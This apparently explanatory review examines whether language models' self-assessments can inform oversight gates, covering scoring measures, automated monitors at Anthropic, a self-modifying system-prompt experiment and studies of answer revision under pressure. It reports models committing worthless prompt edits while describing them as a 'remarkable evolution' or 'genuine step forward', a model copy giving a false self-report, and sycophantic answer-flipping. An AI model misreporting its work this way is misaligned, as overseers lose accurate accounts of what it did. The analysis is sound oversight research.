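# How far language models' assessments of their own work can be trusted in oversight decisions

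## What an oversight gate asks of a model, and what the answer is worth

An oversight gate is a point where an AI system's proposed action or change goes ahead, stops, or waits for a human decision. Gates matter most for agents, which are systems built around a large language model (a program trained to predict text) that use software tools to edit files, run commands and send messages. Many gates rely partly on a self-assessment, the model's own judgement of its output or action. This may be a confidence figure, a risk score, or a plain statement that the job is finished. Researchers can test how far to trust these answers by comparing them with an independent check of the same work.

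### Two gates

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical assignment for a coding agent. The agent implements a feature in a large code repository, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a formal request to merge a patch (a set of edits) into the shared version of the code. A harness, the software around the model, sequences the model's steps, validates its outputs and handles failures. The paper lists approval gates among the elements of harness design, so the gate is ordinary code outside the model. It receives the pull request, may send the model a question about it, and then merges the patch, refuses it or notifies a maintainer.

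Suppose an assistant that handles somebody's correspondence has drafted a reply to a supplier and is about to send it. A maintainer can often revert a bad merge within minutes, but nobody can take back an email that the supplier has read. The email also comes with little evidence beyond the draft and the thread it answers, whereas the patch comes with test results.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, points out that frameworks such as LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, give developers a ready-made function for halting an agent until a person responds. This makes the pause easy to build, but the frameworks don't evaluate the policy behind it, which most teams set by intuition.

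### Four questions

The obvious question is whether the proposal is correct. The patch is correct if the new feature does what the request described and breaks nothing else. The email is correct if its delivery date matches the one in the order. A test or a lookup can usually answer this, at least in part.

Risk is separate, because it concerns what follows if the proposal turns out badly. A patch that deletes an old database table may be correct and still deserve human review, while a misspelt code comment harms nobody. Risk also has no agreed set of correct answers. Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, weighted towards hard cases, and had a language model label them under three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Agreement between the personas was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1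 when they always agree. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Personas are a weak substitute for people, so the kappa figure deserves little trust. Still, human reviewers would plausibly disagree about whether an agent may rewrite a project's version history without asking.

Another question is whether the change is needed. A change is unnecessary if it leaves things no better than doing nothing would, as when a patch rewrites a function that already worked or an email reminds a supplier of a date she confirmed yesterday. The patch and the email may both be flawless. To judge need, an evaluator has to compare the proposal with doing nothing, and the proposal alone seldom shows what would happen without it.

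A gate may also ask whether the task is done. A patch can be correct, safe and needed but fix only one of the two bugs in the report. An agent that wrongly reports that it has finished leaves work undone, and one that wrongly reports that it hasn't keeps going and may make changes that nobody wanted. If a gate asks only "Is this OK?", the model's answer could be about whether the work is correct, safe, needed or complete, and there is no way to know which.

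All four call for a self-assessment rather than a self-report, which is a model's statement about what it did or why it did it. "This patch is correct" is a self-assessment, and "I ran the full test suite before submitting" is a self-report. A developer can often check the claim about the test suite directly against the harness's log of commands, but no log records whether the patch is correct.

### How to score the answers

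Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 80% confidence in each of 50 patches and 40 of them work, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 25 work, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Good calibration does not by itself make an answer useful at a gate. If an agent's patches work 70% of the time and it reports 70% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help decide which patches to hold back.

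An oversight gate needs a score that tends to be higher for good cases than for bad ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a random good case scores higher than a random bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two good patches score 90 and 70, and two bad ones score 80 and 40. The good patch scores higher in three of the four possible good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives every good patch 99 and every bad patch 95 has an AUROC of 1 despite very poor calibration. A gate could use those scores with a cut-off of 97, but someone would first have to work out that value.

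Many gates get only a yes or a no. The usual measure for these is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases blocked and the share of good cases approved. If 90 of 100 draft emails are fine and a gate approves all 100, it is right 90% of the time. But it has approved all of the good emails and blocked none of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average.

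How well a model judges work can also depend on who produced it. A judgment is on-policy when the model assesses something it has just produced, as when a coding agent rates the patch it has just finished, and off-policy when the material comes from elsewhere, such as a patch by a human colleague. Test results for one kind of judgment may not carry over to the other. A model that spots a mistake in a colleague's patch may miss the same mistake in its own, because the misunderstanding that led to the mistake can also shape the review.

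### One thousand proposed changes

In this invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are needed and 300 are unnecessary. Before each change goes in, the gate prompts the model to say whether the change is necessary, and lets it through if the model answers yes. The model answers yes for 95% of the needed changes, but also for 90% of the unnecessary ones.

So 665 needed changes and 270 unneeded ones pass. Of these 935 changes, 71% are needed, compared with 70% if there were no gate. Now suppose the model called only 20% of the unneeded changes necessary and answered as before on the needed ones.

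| | Says yes to 90% of unneeded changes | Says yes to 20% of unneeded changes |
|---|---|---|
| Needed changes that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Unneeded changes that pass | 270 | 60 |
| All changes that pass | 935 | 725 |
| Share of passing changes that are needed | 71% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.5% | 87.5% |

The 95% is the same in both columns. All the improvement comes from the other rate.

The general formula makes the reason plain. Let *q* be the share of proposed changes that are needed, *a* the share of needed changes the model calls necessary, and *b* the share of unneeded changes it calls necessary. Among the changes that pass, the needed share is

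*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If *a* equals *b*, the expression reduces to *q*, whatever their common value. For example, if a model answers "necessary" in 95% of all cases, whether or not they are necessary, the cases it selects contain the same share of necessary ones as the full set. Choosing by coin flip gives the same result. The answer is useful only to the extent that the two rates differ, and balanced accuracy, which equals one half plus (*a* − *b*)/2, tracks that difference directly. The difference is 5 percentage points for the weak gate and 75 for the strong one.

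The weak gate also does some harm. It blocks 65 changes, 35 of which were needed, so it rejects more good work than bad. It decides 69.5% of cases correctly, half a percentage point less than a gate that approves everything.

A model may call 90% of unneeded changes necessary for different reasons. One is a capability gap, where the evaluator misses something a more capable one would find in the same evidence, such as a function elsewhere in the repository that already does the job. Another is a structural gap, where no evaluator could tell whether the change was needed, because the evidence shown would be the same either way. A third is a missing procedure, where the evaluator could tell from the evidence but does so only once someone specifies which comparison to make, such as running the old code on the failing input before judging the new code.

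A more capable model can close a capability gap, but only more evidence can close a structural gap, and a better instruction may be enough to supply a missing procedure. Balanced accuracy alone can't distinguish these problems, because any of them could produce a score of 52.5%. An experimenter has to vary the model, the evidence and the instructions separately to find the cause.

### Why gates ask the model at all

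A model's yes can be worth little, but the volume of work makes it hard to have a person check every proposal instead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck inside the company as a result.

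Individual agent actions are far more numerous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people. Anthropic instead passes every action through an automated monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to humans.

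At a ratio of one flagged transcript in 2,000, much depends on the ranking. The 50 cases are worth a human's time only if the automated stages put the right ones at the top, and no person sees any that they rank too low.

Reviewers also tire, so a guard that escalates more decisions (passes them to a human instead of acting on them) may not be safer. Turan compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. Most people would pick the second as safer, but by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is clicking from habit and may miss a dangerous action late in the queue.

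To see what this does to safety, Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first *C* reviews and then declines. The chance of catching a dangerous action on review number *ℓ* is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With *C* set at 25, the reviewer caught every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th on. A language model, helped by fixed rules for the clear cases, gave each of the 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard escalated every action that reached a threshold. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best threshold escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With *C* at 50, so that the reviewer stayed accurate for longer, the best threshold escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when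 everything was escalated.

These numbers come from a simulated reviewer, and no human reviewed the queue. Turan openly says that the harm from excessive escalation follows from the assumption that reviewers grow less attentive. The test set also counts any action that warrants approval as dangerous, which makes 83 of its 125 actions dangerous, a much larger proportion than an ordinary working day would contain. These doubts don't undermine the general idea that each needless question uses up attention that a later one may need.

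Under the formula, the simulated reviewer's reliability never falls below 0.2, so even the last review in a long queue can catch a dangerous action. If the guard's scores were random, shortening the queue would remove dangerous and safe actions in the same proportion. The reviewer would then catch fewer dangerous actions on average, so escalating every action would be the best policy. Escalating fewer actions helps only when the scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones, as with the 1,000 changes. A gate can therefore use a model's self-assessment to save human attention only to the extent that the self-assessment distinguishes between the two.

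The guard was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones on Turan's hard cases. To miss no dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly every safe one. Claude Sonnet did slightly better than the smaller Claude Haiku on a summary measure of error (0.351 against 0.373, where lower is better), but each figure comes from a single run, and Turan concedes that the gap may be no larger than the disagreement over the labels. Both models scored actions from a prepared list, so the test was off-policy.

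Asking the model is still attractive because it can answer at every step without tiring and already has the task in its context, whereas a human reviewer would first have to read up on it. A developer who gives up the model's answer needs another way to choose the few cases a person will see.

### A developer's evidence about itself

Developers use model ratings in their public evidence too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures meant to show the public how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. One of them, the R&D Automation Index, grades the company's research and development on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under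 close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that the index draws on Slack messages and other internal records, and that it put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and published the result as evidence about Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

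The two rates from the invented example apply here almost unchanged. The first is how often the rater awards "leads" to work that a careful human would also grade as "leads", and the second is how often it awards "leads" to work in which Claude only collaborated. The February figure offers some reassurance about the second rate, because a rater that habitually promoted collaborative work to AL4 would have put more than 1% of that month's work there. This reasoning assumes that the same rater graded both months in the same way, and it gets weaker as the work changes. By August, more of the work probably lay close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", where a lenient grader would inflate the figure most.

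Outside checks are the obvious remedy, and Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators who will monitor metrics of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of outside scrutiny. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, had extensive access to the company and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR reported that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

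## Models that rewrite their own instructions and decide when to stop

At most oversight gates, a model gives an opinion about a change and something else acts on it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let a model do both for changes to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. The model decided whether a change was needed, proposed and tested each edit, chose whether to keep it, and decided when the task was done and when to stop.

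### The loop

Every run starts from an empty system prompt, which Stroganov calls level 0. A trained model with no system prompt still answers as an ordinary assistant, so level 0 is a working baseline. The model drafts a system prompt, holds test conversations with a copy of itself that runs on the draft, and writes up the results. It can then abandon the draft, commit it as the next level, or declare convergence, meaning that no further change would help. After a commit, it leaves a note on what changed and why, then starts again from the new prompt. A run that hasn't converged normally ends at level 20.

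Six models from 2024 and 2025 went through the loop: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. Each worked in three modes that differ only in their goal. Freedom mode sets no goal and lets the model decide how to use the tools. In happiness mode the goal is for the model to make itself happier, and in improvement mode it is to make itself better, but the instructions don't define "happier" or "better". The instructions for all three modes make clear that stopping is acceptable. Each model had three runs in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

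### Who stopped

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Share of all runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

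The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, at about level 3 on average. GPT-4o stopped once, at level 2 of a freedom run. To check whether GPT-4o would stop beyond the limit of 20 levels, Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs by hand to level 101, and it still hadn't converged.

For the other models, "did not stop" means only that they hadn't stopped by about level 20. One of Grok's happiness runs converged at level 20, so it would have counted as a failure if the limit had been slightly lower. Grok's three improvement runs ended at level 18 or 19 because they hit a limit on input length.

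Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mostly on the model and only secondarily on the mode. That describes the Claude models and GPT-4o well. Opus stopped in nine runs and GPT-4o in one, and if both had the same underlying tendency to stop, a gap that wide would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. But the Claude models stopped in every run, so including them obscures how much the mode mattered for the others. The other four models stopped in 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs.

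A likely reason is that when the instruction is to produce a better version, stopping looks like failing to do the task, even if the instructions also allow it. Improvement mode is also the closest of the three modes to ordinary use, since developers usually ask an agent to improve something. The four models failed to stop unprompted in 11 of 12 runs, so a developer could not have relied on them to do so.

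### Drafts and tests

Before a model declares convergence, it has many chances to turn down a change, because it can discard any draft.

| Model | Drafts written | Drafts committed | Share discarded | Test conversations per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 25 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 27 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 283 | 159 | 44% | 5.3 |
| Grok-4 | 138 | 113 | 18% | 5.0 |
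| GPT-5.1 | 146 | 123 | 16% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 252 | 243 | 4% | 2.8 |

GPT-4o kept 96% of the drafts it wrote. Unless nearly all of them were real improvements, it must also have approved most of the ones that weren't, as the weak gate in the invented example did.

The discard rates make the Claude models look somewhat better than they should. A discarded draft may be an earlier wording of one that the model later committed, and a model that stops after two levels has few commits to compare with its drafts. Models with higher discard rates also didn't consistently stop more often. Gemini discarded 44% of its drafts and seldom stopped, while Grok discarded 18% and stopped in two-thirds of its runs.

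How much a model tests matters less than whether its tests could show that a change is unnecessary. A model can check this directly by asking the same question under the old prompt and the new one. In improvement mode, Opus did this with 13 questions, Gemini with five, Sonnet with four, Grok with two and GPT-5.1 with one. GPT-4o never did, although it held 531 test conversations in that mode.

GPT-4o's tests were often small talk. One of them, from happiness mode, opens with "Hello, how is your day going?" and moves on to joy, then challenges, then mindfulness, without returning to any earlier answer. Opus more often questioned the copy about what it had just written. In one exchange, the copy claimed that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" several times. Opus could catch this false self-report because it had the prompt, and the copy withdrew the claim when Opus pointed out that the word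 wasn't there.

However, comparing versions didn't always lead a model to stop. Gemini made more comparisons than Sonnet but never stopped in improvement mode. Grok never stopped in that mode either, although it reused 37 questions from earlier levels to check whether earlier gains had lasted.

### How the edits went on

The models that kept going did so in different ways, and GPT-4o did it by replacing words. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the long run, but at a typical step about 30% of the distinct words were new. Between levels 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections in the same order and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", "Adaptive" to "Dynamic" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". In its note justifying this commit, GPT-4o described the change as a "remarkable evolution".

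Grok mostly added words. At level 18 of one improvement run, it only inserted "health literacy" into a list. The accompanying note describes a "genuine step forward" towards a more health-conscious assistant, and cites a batch of test conversations in support. Gemini replaced the whole character at each level. In improvement mode, it went from a "Strategic Thought Partner" at level 5 to an "Insight Engine" at level 20. In happiness mode, it began each new persona by finding fault with the last, so none could ever be good enough. In the same mode, GPT-5.1 kept granting itself permissions, such as being allowed to like how it works, and one prompt grew to about 2,800 words.

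Something similar happens outside system prompts. *The Mirror Loop*, an informal experiment posted online, repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to improve their previous answer without giving them new information. The wording got smoother while the content stopped changing. Because the models were repeatedly told to continue, the experiment can't show whether any of them would have stopped on its own. It does suggest that empty rewriting also occurs in models other than GPT-4o, including those in the Claude family.

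A model might also recognise that it is getting nowhere and carry on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes this in small agents that search for information with tools. Even when an agent's context included its own verdicts at every step, with a running count of the results it had judged useless, the count didn't make it stop. GPT-4o and Grok seem different because they report real progress in their notes at each commit. But a model's justification for a commit may not accurately describe why it made the commit.

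### Old and new answers side by side

To find out whether the committed edits changed anything, Stroganov audited a sample from the improvement runs. For each sampled edit, the model answered a question it had itself used to test the new prompt, once under the old prompt and once under the new. A judge chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, then chose again with the order of the answers reversed. An answer won if the judge chose it both times; otherwise, the audit recorded the pair as indistinguishable.

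The run's own model served as the judge, working under the old prompt. The audit covered 76 comparisons over 58 edits and left out Gemini because Google no longer offered it by the time of the analysis.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
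| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The new prompt won 18 of the 76 comparisons. In the other 58, judging by that one question, the edit was unnecessary or harmful. A single question can miss a benefit, though. An edit about "health literacy", for example, would hardly affect an answer about spreadsheets.

The Claude models had the best results, largely because of their first commits, which replaced an empty prompt. Opus won five of six of these comparisons and Sonnet won four of six. The two models made only three later edits between them. In the six comparisons that tested those edits, the new prompt won two, the old prompt won two, and two were ties. Across all five models, edits to an existing prompt produced 9 wins, 11 losses and 40 ties. First prompts did not reliably beat an empty prompt either. They won 9 of 16 comparisons, and GPT-5.1 lost both of its comparisons.

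GPT-5.1's result is the most useful for finding a cause, because the same model made both judgments. In the loop, it committed the edits. When shown the old and new prompts' answers without labels, it preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new one's three times. Its tools had allowed this comparison all along, but the model had tried it with only one question in 237 improvement-mode conversations. Since the model hadn't become more capable in between, the result points to a missing procedure rather than a lack of ability.

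But the evidence for this is thin. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. The judge objected mainly to long-windedness, and the audit capped answers at 800 tokens (roughly 600 words), which may have cut off the longer ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five 2026 language models as judges and found that all of them tended to rate the better of two answers less favourably once it was padded. If GPT-5.1 shares this bias, its verdicts may partly reflect the answers' length.

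### When the order decides

All 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, which suggests that it was choosing by position, perhaps by taking whichever answer came first. A judge picking at random between two equal answers would favour the same answer in both orders about half the time, so about 10 of the 20 comparisons would record a winner. The chance that none would is about one in a million. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o's edits did nothing. Stroganov acknowledges that "indistinguishable" means that position outweighed content, not that the judge was undecided.

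A judge like that could overlook a small but real improvement. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often judges change their verdict when two answers swap places, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent again. Their two judges from 2024 were GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of GPT-4o. Swapping changed 37% of verdicts for one and 21% for the other, compared with at most 6% for the judges from 2026.

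Still, the 2024 judges changed their choice on only 37 in 100 pairs, compared with 20 in 20 for GPT-4o. Each of the 2024 pairs had one answer labelled as better, so GPT-4o's answers before and after its edits were probably much more alike than the answers in those pairs. The ties suggest that the edits made no difference large enough to overcome GPT-4o's preference for a position. A better judge might find a smaller difference, so the ties don't rule out a capability gap.

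Discarding verdicts that change with the order seems sound. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with a reference answer on 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict held, but on only 47 to 51% of the pairs where it changed, which is no better than chance. But the audit used a different judge for each model, and position bias can differ widely even within one model family. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 on a measure where 0 means no preference for either position. Many ties may therefore mean that a model's edits made no real difference, that the model is a poor judge, or both.

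Using one strong outside judge for all five models would remove much of this doubt. Stroganov released every pair of answers, so anyone could run that check without repeating the experiment.

### A single test, taken as proof

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At the setting used in these runs, the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a weaker one the next time, so a new prompt may look better by luck. To see whether any model allowed for this, Stroganov searched all 631 commit rationales, evaluation notes and convergence declarations from improvement mode for mentions of sampling variation, repeated tests or unreliable single samples, and read every match.

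No model treated its own test as noisy in any of the 631 texts. Only GPT-5.1 used statistical vocabulary in its notes, and it did so to praise a draft for warning users about small samples. The Claude models based their decisions to stop on one generated conversation per test, the same kind of evidence the other models used to continue.

A keyword search can miss doubts expressed in unusual words, and many of the texts came from GPT-4o's long run. But the models' behavior is consistent with the result, since none of them repeated a test to see how much the answers varied.

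Suppose a model compares one answer from its old prompt with one from its new prompt, and keeps the new prompt whenever its answer looks better. It will keep half of all worthless edits, meaning those that make the prompt neither better nor worse. If a real improvement gives the better answer 80% of the time, this test has a balanced accuracy of 65%. If the model instead made ten comparisons and required eight wins, it would keep about 5% of the worthless edits and 68% of the real improvements, and balanced accuracy would rise to 81%.

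Repeating a test takes no extra ability, so this is another case where the model lacks a procedure. An outside test of each edit could follow the same rule whether or not the model applies it.

The audit has a milder version of the same fault. It judged each pair in both orders, which controls for any preference the judge has for the answer shown first or second, but it generated only one answer under each prompt. Generating the answers again might have changed some verdicts, and two or three changes would matter because each Claude model had ten comparisons or fewer.

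### Whether the Claude models were right to stop

Opus explained its decisions well. In one freedom run, it stopped after 19 test scenarios, reporting no clear failures and no change likely to help. In several runs it asked, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?", which is the right question for a gate meant to catch unnecessary changes.

The experiment doesn't establish that the answers were right. A model that declared convergence at the first opportunity in every run would also score 100%. Testing a decision to stop requires continuing from that point and checking whether later edits help. The audit couldn't do this because it sampled only edits that a model had committed. It therefore excluded the drafts that Opus discarded, some of which may have been improvements. Stroganov accepts that the method reveals almost nothing about models that stop early.

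So the stopping rates measure how readily a model justifies another change, and the models differ greatly in this. There is also some evidence that the justifications GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave were poor. There is little evidence either way about the Claude models' justifications beyond their first commits.

### Model identity and model size

Stroganov links the differences to model identity, which combines several factors that could affect when a model stops. The six models differ in training, release date, developer and probably size, and each may have hidden default instructions from its provider. With only three runs per model in each mode, one different outcome would change a rate by 33 percentage points. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the manuscript. This could have influenced phrases such as "evidence-based minimalism", the paper's label for Claude's approach, but not the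 stopping counts, which come from logs that Stroganov released.

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether more capable models are better at judging when to stop. Opus and Sonnet are the only two models from the same family and generation, and Opus is marketed as the more capable. Both stopped 100% of the time, so the stopping rate can't separate them, and their average stopping levels were almost the same, at 2.8 for Opus and 3.0 for Sonnet. Opus did better in the audit, but that result is based on only ten comparisons for Opus and eight for Sonnet.

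The two OpenAI models are a generation apart, so they are a looser comparison. GPT-5.1 stopped in four runs and GPT-4o in one, but three of GPT-5.1's stops came in freedom mode, where it had no goal to pursue. In improvement mode it stopped in one of three runs, and, judging blind, it decided against its own edits more often than for them. Isolating the effect of size would require several sizes of one model, trained in the same way and given the same task, and an outside standard for when a change is an improvement.

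## Whether larger models leave correct answers alone

Questions with known answers provide an outside standard that self-written system prompts lack. If a model answers correctly and then changes its answer, the change was unnecessary, and such changes can be counted using the answer key. Several researchers have done this with models of different sizes by letting the model answer once, challenging the answer in some way, and asking again.

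### Two rates and a break-even point

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) defines two rates. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct.

Suppose a model is right at first on a share *p* of questions, with harmful rate *h* and beneficial rate *b*. Its accuracy after revising is

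*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*b*,

so revising helps only if *b*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that starts out right half the time gains whenever *b* exceeds *h*. One that starts out right 90% of the time gains only if *b* is more than nine times *h*, because it has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one it could fix. Larger models are usually right more often, so they have to be more selective than small ones just to break even.

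### Asking again without giving a reason

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested the mildest challenge, a request to double-check, on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). The models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, double-checking lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above about 42%, and a model that starts at 80% loses nearly seven percentage points. When six neutral reminders to review the question replaced the single request, the models abandoned 19.7% of their right answers and corrected only 9.6% of their wrong ones.

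Larger commercial models also change their answers when asked to reconsider. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, then asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." GPT-4.1 changed the fewest verdicts (4%) and DeepSeek V3 the most (11%). OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, yet it changed 8.5%. GPT-4.1 had called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so its steadiness may be weak evidence of good judgment.

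These percentages are rough. Jittham also tested flat contradiction, but those figures are inconsistent. With only two possible verdicts, harmful changes in 19.4% of trials and corrections in 6.1% should lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the paper reports a drop of 6.3 points.

### Critiques of varying quality

A bare "Are you sure?" gives a model no argument to evaluate. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, a self-published technical report from 2026, tests whether models can tell a good objection from a bad one. It covers four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model and 969 questions on science and everyday reasoning. After answering each question, the model read a critique, which identified and explained an error if the answer was wrong and described a nonexistent one if it was right. The false critiques were genuine errors by an earlier critic model, so their reasoning was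 often plausible.

Two of Google's Gemma 4 models took the same test. Here balanced accuracy rewards keeping right answers and changing wrong ones.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers changed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47.3% | 82.0% | 99.3% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59.0% | 87.3% | 98.6% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 68.5% | 52.1% | 95.6% | 72% |
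| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.2% | 36.1% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.5% | 37.5% | 93.3% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.2% | 9.9% | 63.7% | 77% |

Within Qwen3.5, the harmful rate falls by more than half between the smallest model and the largest, but not steadily. The 2B model answers more questions correctly than the 0.8B model but also abandons correct answers more often. In an early run on 150 science questions, results improved smoothly with model size, but this pattern did not hold when the test grew to 969 questions.

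The gain is also smaller than the harmful rate suggests, because the 9B model had far more right answers to lose. It lost 29% of all its answers to harmful changes, compared with 39% for the 0.8B model. It is unclear whether the useful changes made up for this, because the experiment counts any change to a wrong answer as a success, even if the new answer is also wrong.

Balanced accuracy gives a fairer picture of a model that changes nearly everything than *d*′, the paper's preferred measure. *d*′ compares the two rates after converting each to a position on a bell curve, and it is very sensitive to rates near 100%. The 0.8B model's *d*′ therefore depends heavily on the roughly four wrong answers, out of 511, that it didn't change. Size seems to matter little by this measure, since the 0.8B model scores 1.55 and the 9B model 1.79, with overlapping confidence intervals.

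Confidence also made more difference to whether larger models kept their right answers. The 9B model abandoned 22% of the right answers it had been more confident in and 51% of the others. The 0.8B model abandoned 81% and 83%, respectively.

The design paired every right answer with a false critique and every wrong answer with a valid one, so a model could do well without reading the critique, by changing the answers it was unsure of. This probably happened to some extent, since a simple classifier using the 9B model's internal activity before any critique appeared could predict, with an AUROC of 0.77, whether the model would respond appropriately. But the critiques also mattered. For the same model and questions, *d*′ was 1.2 with specific critiques and only 0.3 with template critiques, which used identical reasoning every time.

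The two Gemma models show why the harmful rate can be misleading on its own. Gemma 4 26B-A4B abandoned only a tenth of its right answers, but it kept more than a third of its wrong ones after a valid critique. Its balanced accuracy is almost the same as the smaller E4B's.

The 9B model's selectivity was also fragile. In a follow-up on 240 cases, the critiques stayed the same, but a panel of reviewers voted five to two for the wrong course of action. The share of wrong answers that the 9B model changed after a valid critique fell from 91% to 51%, and its *d*′ fell to about zero.

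### Pressure without an argument

Larger models can also be more likely to abandon correct answers. In Hu and Qu's main test, six lines reading "The answer is X" appeared before the model's second answer. X was always wrong, and the lines included no speaker or reasoning. The six models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Among three sizes of the older Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 62.1% at 1.5B parameters to 73.3% at 3B and 91.8% at 7B.

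A plausible explanation is that a more capable model can find the fault in a critique's reasoning, whereas a bare assertion contains no reasoning to check. Larger models may also give more weight to whatever is in their context. But the two experiments used different generations of Qwen and different prompts, so the presence of an argument may not explain the whole difference.

Models of similar size can differ even more. When six simulated peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qu and colleagues found that the share of correct answers abandoned ranged from 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the peers agreed on the right answer, Gemma corrected only 5.0% of its mistakes and Qwen corrected 98.2%. Gemma usually kept its answer and Qwen usually switched, whether or not the peers were right, so their balanced accuracies were 43% and 51%, no better than guessing. Asking models to reflect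 before finalising an answer made them change their answers less often, but not more selectively.

### Why a filter needs to know that the first answer was right

Yibo Hu, a co-author of both of these studies of peer pressure, argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that it is harder than it looks to let models revise their answers while filtering out only the harmful revisions. Hu starts from the cases in which a model changed its answer, and counts the change as harmful if the first answer was right and beneficial if it was wrong. Identifying the harmful revisions among these cases therefore means identifying which first answers were right.

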